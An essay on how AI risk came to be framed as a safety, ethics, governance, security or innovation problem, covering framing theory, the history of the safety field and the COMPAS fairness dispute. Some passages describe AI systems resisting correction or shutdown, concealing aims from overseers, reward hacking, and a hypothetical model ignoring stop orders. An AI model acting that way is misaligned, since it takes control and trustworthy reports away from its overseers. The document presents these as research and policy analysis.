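# How competing framings of AI risk were set, and who shaped them

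## What a problem framing is and how it shapes policy

Governments have heard the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) described as at least four kinds of problem. Some researchers warn that advanced systems may behave in ways their makers did not intend, and that people may eventually lose control of them. Others document systems that treat people unfairly without anyone being held accountable. Lawyers and policy specialists point to weak institutions and missing rules. Defence and intelligence officials worry about criminals and hostile states, or about falling behind a rival. These groups are often discussing the same products, but they blame different parties and ask for different laws.

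Scholars of politics and communication call a way of presenting an issue a framing, or frame. Whoever frames an issue selects what the problem is, what causes it, who is responsible and what should be done. Scholars developed most of the theory while studying subjects other than AI, including nuclear power, car safety and war reporting, and most of it is older than any serious policy on AI.

### How a condition becomes a public problem

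Many bad conditions never reach a government's agenda. People put up with floods or injuries at work for generations if they regard them as fate. A condition becomes a public problem once enough people believe that human action causes it and could change it. Severity alone is not enough. In studies of environmental policy, the political scientists Volker von Prittwitz (1993) and Martin Jänicke (1996) found that the amount of pollution did not explain how energetically governments responded to it.

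Officials can attend to only a few issues at a time, so people with a cause compete for their attention. Political scientists call this competition agenda-setting. Part of it is problem definition, in which the competitors argue over what kind of problem an issue is. *One Health in the public mind*, a study of how people explain diseases that pass from animals to humans, says this argument matters because the definition affects which solutions people will regard as legitimate or feasible.

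Much later work starts from the definition that the communication scholar Robert Entman gave in *Framing* (1993). To frame something is to pick out parts of a situation and make them more noticeable or memorable, in order to promote a particular reading of it. A full frame defines a problem, diagnoses its cause, passes a moral judgment and suggests a remedy. Many texts perform only some of these four functions, and a single sentence can perform several. Entman's example was the "cold war" frame in American news about foreign affairs. Journalists treated certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the source, condemned atheistic aggression, and commended American support for the other side.

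Entman thought that what a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American political leaders argued over whether to remedy Iraq's seizure of Kuwait with war soon or with sanctions now and probably war later. Hardly any of them argued for negotiation, so journalists did not treat it as news. Few members of the public took it up, and politicians then felt no pressure to consider it. Such omissions are also hard to study in AI policy, because a remedy that nobody in authority discusses leaves very little trace in the record.

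### Who or what is to blame

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone sorted explanations of harm by whether someone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result.

| | Intended result | Unintended result |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | Intentional cause: someone knowingly does harm | Inadvertent cause: side effects, carelessness, neglect |
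| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause: people or machines carry out another's will | Accidental cause: weather, earthquakes, bad luck |

Real events rarely fit in just one cell. In 2018, Hawaii's authorities sent out a false warning of an incoming missile. According to *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in an open textbook on public administration, human error set off the alert, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. People who focus on the error will want better staff training, while those who focus on the flaw will want a new system.

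Stone argued that political actors fight over how a problem's cause is classified, because the classification determines who has to pay, stop or change. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) shifted the blame for deaths on American roads from bad luck and bad driving to car makers' design choices. Congress legislated on car design the next year. An accepted causal story also gives some people standing as "fixers" and gives victims who had nothing else in common a reason to act together.

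Stone classed machines that run amok as accidents. Anyone who wants to hold an AI company responsible for a system that disregards its instructions therefore has to move the story into the inadvertent category, by showing that the company knew of the fault or should have looked for it. The company has reason to call the failure an accident, or to blame a user who meant harm. When a system is unfair, its developer may attribute the biased output to an oversight in the data, while critics reply that the system does just what an unfair institution built it to do, which makes the cause mechanical.

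Some stories attribute harm to a whole arrangement of markets, institutions and history. Stone doubted that such stories were politically useful. No single actor controls the whole arrangement, so nobody in particular has to act, and the effect is close to calling the harm an accident. People who present AI as a failure of governance therefore have to name a legislature or an agency that could act.

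### When policymakers act, and where

Even a persuasive account of a problem can go years without prompting action. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon explained this timing by describing three largely separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, officials notice conditions through statistics, disasters and complaints about existing programmes. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and drop most of them. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023), a study of US federal documents on AI, lists technical and financial feasibility and acceptable values among the tests a proposal has to pass. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office.

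Occasionally the streams come together and a policy window opens, usually briefly. Policy entrepreneurs, who may be officials, academics, lobbyists or campaigners, then try to attach their preferred solution to the current problem. Many of them had the solution long before the problem arose. In *Framing the Problem*, Knaggård (2013) criticized scholars for concentrating on solutions and neglecting the problem stream. She argued that what happens in that stream sets the conditions under which an entrepreneur can attach a solution at all.

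Disasters open windows for policy change partly because they concentrate harm in one place and time. Kingdon's followers often point out that a plane crash with 200 deaths draws more attention than 200 fatal car accidents. By that logic, one spectacular AI incident should move legislators more than thousands of separate unfair decisions about loans or benefits, even when those decisions do more harm in total. Legislators then often turn to ideas that already exist. Thomas Birkland (2004) found that earlier disasters, such as the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103, had already put many ideas for aviation security "on the shelf" before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

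In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones added that it matters which institution decides an issue. They used "policy image" for the mix of fact and feeling through which people understand an issue, and "venue" for an institution with authority to decide on it. A change in either can change the other. In the 1950s most Americans associated civilian nuclear power with progress, and a small group of supportive officials, legislators and companies ran it. Opponents recast it as a danger and took their case to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Each new venue gave the negative image more publicity, which drew in more venues. Policy that had barely changed for years then changed quickly.

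No government body is the obvious one to handle AI. A trade ministry has economists, an equality regulator has specialists in discrimination law, and members of a defence committee hold security clearances. A government that assigns AI to one of these bodies has partly decided what kind of problem AI is.

### Threats and exceptional measures

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, took the study of framing in a different direction by treating security as something that speakers do with words. A person with standing, typically a political leader, declares that something of value (a state, a people, an economy) faces a threat to its existence, and therefore demands measures outside normal politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The declaration alone is a "securitising move". Securitisation succeeds when the relevant audience accepts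 the threat as real and tolerates breaking the usual rules to meet it. The three scholars were wary of this process because it cuts debate short, and they generally preferred issues to return to ordinary politics.

Securitisation and the security framing of AI overlap only in part. An official who wants banks to patch their software against AI-assisted fraud is treating AI as a security problem but asking for nothing exceptional. A researcher who tells ministers that AI could end human life, and that they must halt its development by emergency decree, is making a securitising move even though the researcher names no enemy. The inventors of securitisation theory never specified who the audience is (voters, parliament, a handful of officials) or how far a measure must depart from routine to count as exceptional.

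### Five framings of AI

The table sets out the four risk framings and a fifth, the innovation framing, whose supporters think the main danger is holding AI back. "Frontier AI" is a policy term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

| Framing | Problem | Cause | Responsible party | Typical remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI systems may behave in ways their makers did not intend, up to loss of human control | Training and testing methods that cannot guarantee behaviour; haste | Developers of frontier AI | Tests before release, licences, limits or pauses on development, safety research |
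| Ethics | AI systems treat people unfairly and concentrate power without accountability | Skewed data, careless design, unequal power between users of a system and its subjects | Companies and public bodies that build or deploy AI | Bias audits, impact assessments, rights of explanation and appeal, bans on some uses |
| Governance | Institutions, incentives and rules are inadequate to the technology | Commercial competition, gaps in the law, regulators without staff or information | Legislatures, regulators, international bodies | New agencies, reporting duties, liability law, treaties |
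| Security | Criminals or hostile states use AI to do harm, or a rival state gets ahead | Adversaries' intentions; theft or export of models and chips | Adversaries abroad; defence, intelligence and trade officials at home | Export controls, protection against theft, vetted access, military investment |
| Innovation | Society loses growth and progress if AI is held back | Heavy or conflicting rules; shortages of skills, computing power and capital | Legislators and regulators | Research funding, training, lighter or uniform rules |

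Schiff (2024) uses different categories in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*: innovation, ethics and competition with China. He notes that a safety frame has gained ground more recently. His competition frame fits two rows of the table, since fear of China concerns both national security and economic leadership. The security row also includes two worries that can lead to conflicting policies. An official worried about misuse wants fewer people to have a powerful model, while one worried about a rival state may want the country's own firms and armed forces to have it sooner.

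Speakers mix these framings freely, and a single speech may contain all five. The most useful evidence of a speaker's main framing is usually the remedy they ask for and whom it would bind.

### One model, five readings

Suppose a company plans to release a general-purpose model next month. Its own tests found three awkward results. The model finds and exploits software flaws better than most professionals. It gives wrong answers 3% of the time to most users but 6% of the time to people who write in a certain dialect. And in 4 of 1,000 test runs, it continued its task after being told to stop.

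A safety researcher focuses on the four runs. The researcher reads them as evidence that the training method does not secure obedience, though a 0.4% defect rate might draw no comment in an office product. Because the researcher expects the consequences to grow as models become more capable, they conclude that the company should hold the release until outside testers can explain the failures. The researcher does not use the dialect figures in this argument, and a model that reliably obeyed an unfair employer would pass their test.

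A campaigner for the ethics framing cares most about the 3% and the 6%, and asks who wrote the test questions and which hospitals and benefits offices have already signed contracts. The campaigner wants an independent audit with published results, a right of appeal for anyone the model misjudges, and a ban on using the model in benefits decisions until the gap closes. None of these measures addresses the model's hacking ability, and if auditors get access to the model itself, it may become easier to steal.

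An intelligence official reading the file sees a weapon. The official would give the model to vetted defenders first, guard the underlying files against theft and run further tests in secret. That secrecy would make the campaigner's public audit very hard to carry out, and the dialect speakers would drop out of the discussion altogether. The official would treat the four runs in which the model disobeyed mainly as a weakness that an enemy could exploit.

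To a specialist in regulation, the main problem is that only the company knows the test results and decides what to do about them. The specialist's remedy is a legal duty to report the results, an agency with power to act on them, and liability for harm. But a legislature might need two years to pass such a law, and the release is next month.

An adviser on economic growth focuses on the economic losses from delay. The adviser argues that customers will complain about the dialect errors, that the company or a competitor will then fix them, and that voluntary standards are enough for the other problems. Measures that take effect before anyone is harmed look wasteful to this adviser, but they may be the only ones that come in time if a model can break into computer networks.

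A minister who has listened to all five visitors might well settle on "testing before release", since even the growth adviser could accept a short voluntary test. But the five would still disagree about what the tests should measure, who should run them, who may read the results, and whether a bad result stops the release. Much of the conflict over framing takes place at this later stage, after everyone has nominally agreed on a remedy.

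### What counts as evidence of influence

Suppose also that a research institute lobbied the minister. Claims about its influence could then be of three kinds, each needing different evidence. The institute had *access* if the minister or their staff heard it. There was *uptake* if its wording or proposal appeared in the minister's policy. It had an *effect* only if the policy would have been different without it. Writers on AI policy, both friendly and hostile, readily move from claiming access to claiming an effect.

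Word counts in documents are good evidence that writers have adopted a phrase. A researcher can find when the phrase first appeared, follow it from a pamphlet into a draft law and measure how far it displaced other phrases. Word counts cannot show that the phrase changed readers' thinking, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. Dates help somewhat, but Schiff, who compared the timing of public and congressional messages about AI, still described such a match as congruence, not strict causation.

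Funding records show who could pay for staff, fellowships and conferences. They also provide evidence of access to government, most directly when a grant places someone in a government office. They are weak evidence that the funding had an effect, because funders tend to choose people who already agree with them, and a grant may follow a change of opinion as easily as cause it.

Interviews can provide evidence about all three grades. Participants remember meetings and discarded drafts that a count of published documents would miss. They also exaggerate their own importance, or understate it when influence looks improper. An account of effect is more credible when opponents confirm it and when dated drafts support it.

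Experiments come closest to isolating the effect of framing, at least on individuals. Entman recounts the best-known one, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1984). They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the certain option was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same option was worded as "400 people will die", only 22% chose it.

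In politics, however, people usually hear competing frames. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) found that people who heard two opposing frames together relied on the values they already held, which suggests that one-sided experiments overstate the effect of framing in an open debate. Evidence on legislators is scarcer. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), an article about an experiment with US state legislators, reports that arguments about ethical harm engaged them as much as arguments about economic competitiveness, whatever their party. This effect on attention may not carry over to votes, and an experiment of this kind cannot show which framing would remain persuasive after a year of lobbying.

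### Whether framings lead or follow

A sceptic may doubt that framings shape policy. On this view, politicians respond to events and shifting interests, then pick the language that suits what they were going to do anyway. Entman himself called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", which implies that the power comes before the frame. *News framing*, by the communication scholar de Vreese, distinguishes frame-building, in which frames emerge, from frame-setting, in which they meet an audience's existing leanings. The sceptic's objection is that scholars notice frame-setting and forget how far events and interests control frame-building.

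*Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage in the United States, found that reporters first treated measles as an accident of nature that a new vaccine could prevent. Later they blamed parents who knew too little and politicians who cut programmes without seeing the consequences, and eventually individuals who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone had linked stories of deliberate wrongdoing with conservative politics, so by that measure the coverage became more conservative. Vaccination policy moved the other way, with a larger federal role and wider local powers to require the vaccine. The case counts against the idea that press stories steer policy, but it is weaker evidence about the framings that officials use among themselves, which may have differed from those in the newspapers.

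At the other extreme, the legal scholar Claire Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that the stories policymakers tell themselves determine what AI regulation covers and what it leaves out. In this strong form, the claim is hard to test, because one can find a story to fit almost any law after the fact.

Some observations would help decide between the two views. If officials had adopted a framing and its remedy before the event or the change of interest that supposedly produced them, the sceptic is wrong about that case. If two governments with similar economies and industries face the same incident and choose different remedies in line with their earlier framings, that is evidence that the framing mattered. A company that calls for licences while they would hamper its competitors has shown nothing about its beliefs, but if it keeps calling for them once they would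 bind the company itself, interest no longer explains its position. On the other hand, if a government changes its vocabulary from "safety" to "security" while the same staff run the same tests on the same models, the new framing has followed the politics and had little effect.

Findings from other fields suggest that framings affect the content of policy more than its timing. Earlier arguments had not been enough to get Congress to adopt the aviation measures of 2001, and it acted only after the attacks. But those arguments had determined which proposals were ready by then and which were not. If AI follows the same pattern, events and interests will mostly explain when governments acted, and framings will do more to explain which remedies were ready.

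## How machine intelligence came to be seen as a safety problem, 1960 to 2017

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) entirely rejected the assumption, common in the 1950s, that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it and that they could therefore always control it. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His evidence was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat the person who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

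Wiener worried that such machines act fast and follow instructions literally. An operator may not understand what a fast machine is doing until it has finished, and so may not know when to switch it off. The machine also pursues the goal it was given, which may not be what its owner meant. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output could go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points in a way that destroys the nation, if the rules of the game do not match what the country wants.

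The bottle factory and war machine in Wiener's essay do exactly what people told them to do, but Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads the essay as a warning that capable machines may question human control and try to reverse it. One passage gives this reading some support. Wiener remarked that slaveholders wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, and that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

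In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway improvement. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed every person at such work could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition almost nobody studied for decades.

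### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the argument about control

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, did more than anyone to change that. In 2000 he founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he coined the term "friendly AI" for systems that would reliably act on human values. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field.

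The philosopher Nick Bostrom pursued the same concerns at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a small part of a gift of more than £70 million to Oxford in 2005 paid for the institute and was enough to employ a few people for three years. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience. Bostrom illustrates it with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

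1. Skill at reaching goals does not bring good goals with it. A system could plan brilliantly and want nothing but paperclips.
2. People cannot write down everything they care about, so any goal they give a machine will leave things out. The paperclip maker's owners also wanted air and farmland, but the goal mentions only paperclips.
3. Nearly every goal gives a system reason to gather resources and to keep running. A machine that is off makes no paperclips, so it will resist correction even if it has no fear of death.
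4. A system that understands its overseers will behave well while they can still correct it. Good test results therefore become less reassuring as the system grows more capable.
5. Once the system is more capable than its overseers, they cannot stop it. If it reached that point quickly, through something like Good's explosion, they would get no second attempt.

Bostrom concluded that people have to solve the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. Much of the dispute since then has been over whether such a machine would resist being shut down and how quickly its capability would grow. Critics argue that a system without one stable goal may have no reason to resist shutdown, and that if capability grows gradually, people will see small failures first and can improve their methods. Bostrom's supporters reply that people would not get that warning from a system able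 to hide its failures.

### A new vocabulary for machine-learning researchers

At first, the argument persuaded few of the people who built AI systems. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed this kind of work as "very fringe". In the summer of 2016, the White House held four symposia on AI. Conn (2016), who watched them all for the Future of Life Institute, noted in *Transcript* that researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

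The Future of Life Institute was trying to bring the two sides together. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and three others had founded it in 2014, and in January 2015 it held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the meeting a landmark. More than 8,000 people eventually signed the open letter that came out of it. The signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", so that systems would do what people want. The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence, so a researcher who thought Bostrom's book absurd could sign it.

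In 2016, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al.). They called their subject "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. They acknowledged the debate about superintelligence but argued that accidents could be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios. They set out five research problems, grouped by cause, and used an office-cleaning robot as their running example.

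| Problem | Cause | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Wrong objective | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective | Cover a mess so that its camera no longer sees any |
| Scalable supervision | Right objective, but too expensive to check often | Throw out a stray phone because it cannot ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Learning process | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
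| Distributional shift | Learning process | Use habits from a factory floor that are dangerous in an office |

Wiener would have recognised the mistakes about objectives among the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The list omits the claims that made Bostrom's argument frightening, that a capable system will resist correction and conceal its aims. A graduate student could work on the five problems with existing software. OpenAI's *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, a blog post announcing the paper, called them very practical and noted that some were already being added to Gym, OpenAI's toolkit for testing learning systems.

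### What the word "accident" changed

Deborah Stone classed machines that run amok as accidents, but the risk described in *Superintelligence* was harder to classify because neither the machine nor the harm existed yet. The book's account came closest to the diffuse kind of story that Stone thought politically weak. In it, all of humanity was at risk from a system that some unknown developer might build, so no particular party had to act.

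The six researchers defined "accident" more strictly than everyday use, in which the word can seem to excuse everyone. A computing blog's review, *Concrete problems in AI safety* (2017), quotes their full definition. Accidents may happen when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other machine-learning errors. Stone would call such a cause inadvertent, not accidental. This account made the engineer responsible and included little about the executive who sets the release date or the company that profits from it. The remedy was better engineering, which the paper's readers were well placed to supply, and this gave them the standing that Stone said causal stories confer on "fixers".

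Some people who feared extinction liked the word "accident" for tactical reasons. An official who would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction might be willing to discuss accidents, starting with car crashes and moving on to worse ones. Others in the same circles objected that an accident is a departure from normal working, whereas they feared a system that worked exactly as its makers had specified. The disagreement never fully went away. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple definition, on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They find that this definition conflicts with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk, but they regard that way of talking as unfortunate.

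The Future of Life Institute's second large meeting, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced a document that used both vocabularies. Its 23 principles include strict controls on systems that improve themselves, which was Good's worry, but also privacy and an explanation for any automated decision in court. *Activism by the AI Community* says that several thousand AI researchers signed, but the published tally shows only 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, along with 3,923 other people. The principles had no legal force. Other groups later published more than a dozen sets of their own.

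Researchers took up the new vocabulary only gradually. As late as 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* described AI safety as an emerging community with no conference of its own, though by then the main machine-learning meetings regularly held workshops on it.

### The first large grants

Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute within weeks of the Puerto Rico meeting. The other large early donor was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money.

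| Year | Donor | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $10 million |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute, for the same programme | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, over three years | $30 million |
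| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI, over three years | $3.75 million |

These grants come to about $51 million, and well over half went to OpenAI, a laboratory that was trying to build human-level AI. The OpenAI grant came with a board seat for Open Philanthropy's director. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, two of whom, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, as it disclosed when it made the grant. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, later spent much more. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, puts the organisation's spending on advanced AI since January 2024 at more than $205 million.

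### How the community produced knowledge

The fullest study of the people behind the safety framing is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues who had worked together at Princeton. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what it knows. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund. The team looked at whom the fund supported, then at how the wider community recruited people and circulated ideas. The summary on the Princeton CITP website names four sites they analysed.

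The team started with online community-building. Newcomers met the ideas on web forums and then found careers through advice sites. Ahmed said in an interview for Overthink's *Episode 101* that one of these sites, 80,000 Hours, ranked causes by importance, tractability and neglect, and told readers that AI safety scored well on all three. Its job board then directed them to employers, including AI companies.

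Forecasters attached dates and probabilities to a possibility that had seemed distant. Someone who accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe within 20 years has a reason to change careers, even though nobody can check the estimate in time.

Research papers often appeared on the community's forums without peer review. Colleagues could build on them within days, but outsiders seldom examined them. Transformer describes the same habit and gives some of the reasons for it. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary venues, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

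Prize competitions paid outsiders to work on questions the community had chosen. In 2022, for instance, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the risk. The contest invited dissent, but the fund's staff framed the question and decided what counted as a good answer.

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that these practices reinforced one another, and that members who took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations brought the ideas with them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for the field, draws a warning about monoculture from the study and proposes requiring researchers to share their work publicly.

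The study is good evidence of how the community sustained itself in the early 2020s, but weaker evidence about the years before 2017, when there was far less money and no comparable career path. The researchers also did not compare AI safety with other young sciences, many of which depend on close networks and a few patrons too. The study appeared in a special issue whose editors had sought out papers about power in AI, and contributors helped review one another's work. Even so, Transformer's reporting supports the main finding about insularity, and an outlet with that funder had little incentive to exaggerate it.

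### How much the funders explain

Critics of the field often argue that a few rich donors created it. Ahmed told Overthink that the community would not have come to public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now criticises it, gives more weight to beliefs than to money. In the conversation with Hendrix, Torres traced the field to a cluster of futurist ideologies that includes transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology. Torres thinks people would almost certainly not be talking about human-level AI today without those ideologies.

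The simplest version of the claim about donors cannot be right, because Wiener published 55 years before Musk's gift, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom had published the main parts of the argument by the mid-2000s. The later community does not seem to have learned the idea from Wiener. In a post titled *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a writer on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, expressed surprise at how closely the essay matched the forum's own discussions. If people with different patrons reached similar conclusions decades apart, those conclusions probably do not depend on any one patron.

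Money mattered much more in forming a field around the idea. No profession grew out of Good's proviso in 1965, but after 2015 a student could get a doctorate, a grant and a salary for working on it. The clearest probable effect of funding is the Berkeley centre, which Open Philanthropy's grant helped to launch. But its director, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was already arguing in public that AI needed better-specified objectives, and he would presumably have continued without the grant, though with fewer students.

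The people who built the safety field took up Wiener's question about control but mostly left his question about work to others. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted an abrupt end to the demand for purely repetitive factory labour. In a passage from *Cybernetics* (1948), reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he complained that union officials were unprepared for questions about the very existence of labour. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* presents Wiener as an early writer on the social and ethical challenges of computing, so campaigners for the ethics framing have as good a claim to him as the safety field does.

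### First remedies

Nearly everyone in the field could support technical research as a remedy, and most of the early funding went to it. Voluntary caution came next. Under the Asilomar principles, rival developers should cooperate so that none of them cuts corners on safety, and each developer decides what that requires. Hardly anyone prominent in the field was asking governments to stop development, as signatories of a public letter would in 2023.

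These people knew of legal remedies. A paper on research priorities that accompanied the 2015 letter listed liability for self-driving cars and the effects of automation on jobs, and the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants included a project on AI's economic impact. But they treated these matters mainly as topics for study, and seldom asked legislators for a particular law. The Asilomar principles say that the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly, but do not propose a tax or a right for workers to bargain over automation. They also do not mention competition law, which can restrict agreements between rivals to hold back a product, and which regulators could use to limit the concentration of AI development in a few firms.

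Anyone persuaded by Bostrom had a reason to neglect liability, since damages are no use after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. That reasoning does not apply to the cleaning robot. If its maker had to pay for the vase and the electrical fire, the maker would have a financial motive to solve the five problems before selling the robot. Ahmed made a broader complaint, telling Overthink that the community assumed companies would go on selling AI at scale, and so never asked which tasks people could do without AI.

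## How bias and accountability became the ethics of AI, 2013 to 2021

While safety researchers debated machines that did not yet exist, American courts were already using software to help decide who should wait for trial in jail. The software scores a defendant's chance of reoffending from facts such as age and criminal record. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica's account of how it investigated one of these scores, cites a 2013 review of 19 scoring tools by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh. They found that most of the tools had been validated in only one or two American studies, often by the people who developed them. Desmarais found no substantial body of American research on whether the scores were racially biased.

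A field began to form around such questions in 2014. President Obama had called for a 90-day review of big data, and the resulting report warned that decisions based on such data could have discriminatory effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. That December, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, a one-day workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and cited the report in its programme. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil had left a technology job in 2011 to study the subject, when as far as she knew nobody else was interested. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she wrote that she was delighted that people from law, computer science and policy had come together over it. By February 2018 the workshop had grown into a conference, FAT* (2018),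 which expected more than 450 people.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2014 Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, asked the US Sentencing Commission to study whether risk scores were biased. The commission did not, so ProPublica ran its own study and published it as "Machine Bias" in May 2016. Its reporters chose COMPAS, a widely used score sold by Northpointe. They got the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They kept only the people the county had scored before trial and searched criminal records for new offences committed in the two years after scoring. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything above 4 as higher risk.

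| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Scored higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low risk, among those who did reoffend | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those who scored higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

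ProPublica based its claim of bias on the errors in the scores. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have a low score. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both races, since roughly six in ten people of either race who received one went on to reoffend. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the data and also found no predictive bias by race. Both sides calculated correctly but used different definitions of fairness.

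Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two kinds of fairness conflict. Her proof follows from the definitions:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people scored as higher-risk who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders who scored low. If two groups have the same PPV and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ.

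Suppose a court uses a risk score on 1,000 black and 1,000 white defendants, with each group reoffending at its Broward County rate. For both groups, the score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

1. Of the black defendants, 510 will reoffend, and the score flags 306 of them. Those 306 are 60% of all flags, so there are 510 flags, of which 204 are false alarms. That is 42% of the 490 people who would not have reoffended.
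2. Of the white defendants, 390 will reoffend, and the score flags 234 of them. There are 390 flags in total, of which 156 are false alarms. That is 26% of the 610 people who would not have reoffended.

The court could even out the false alarms by setting a higher cutoff for black defendants. But a flagged black defendant would then be more likely to reoffend than a flagged white one, and a judge would have a reason to treat them differently. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for calibration, which requires each score to correspond to the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Calibrated scores can have the same average for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups, only if they predict perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even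 meeting all three conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates of reoffending.

These proofs take the base rates as given. But ProPublica and Northpointe could count only the offences known to the police. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, they will record more offences there for the same conduct. To whatever extent that happened in Broward County, COMPAS was predicting police activity as well as crime.

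### Better scores or no scores

People who define the harm as unequal error can work on it technically by choosing a fairness measure, collecting better data, moving the cutoff and testing again. The proofs mean they have to argue about which measure to choose, but the work may still be worth doing. Chouldechova added that the damage depends on how officials use a score. A false alarm harms a person when a high score leads to a harsher penalty. Some federal officers use a different score to direct efforts at reducing risk, and there a false alarm may bring a person extra help.

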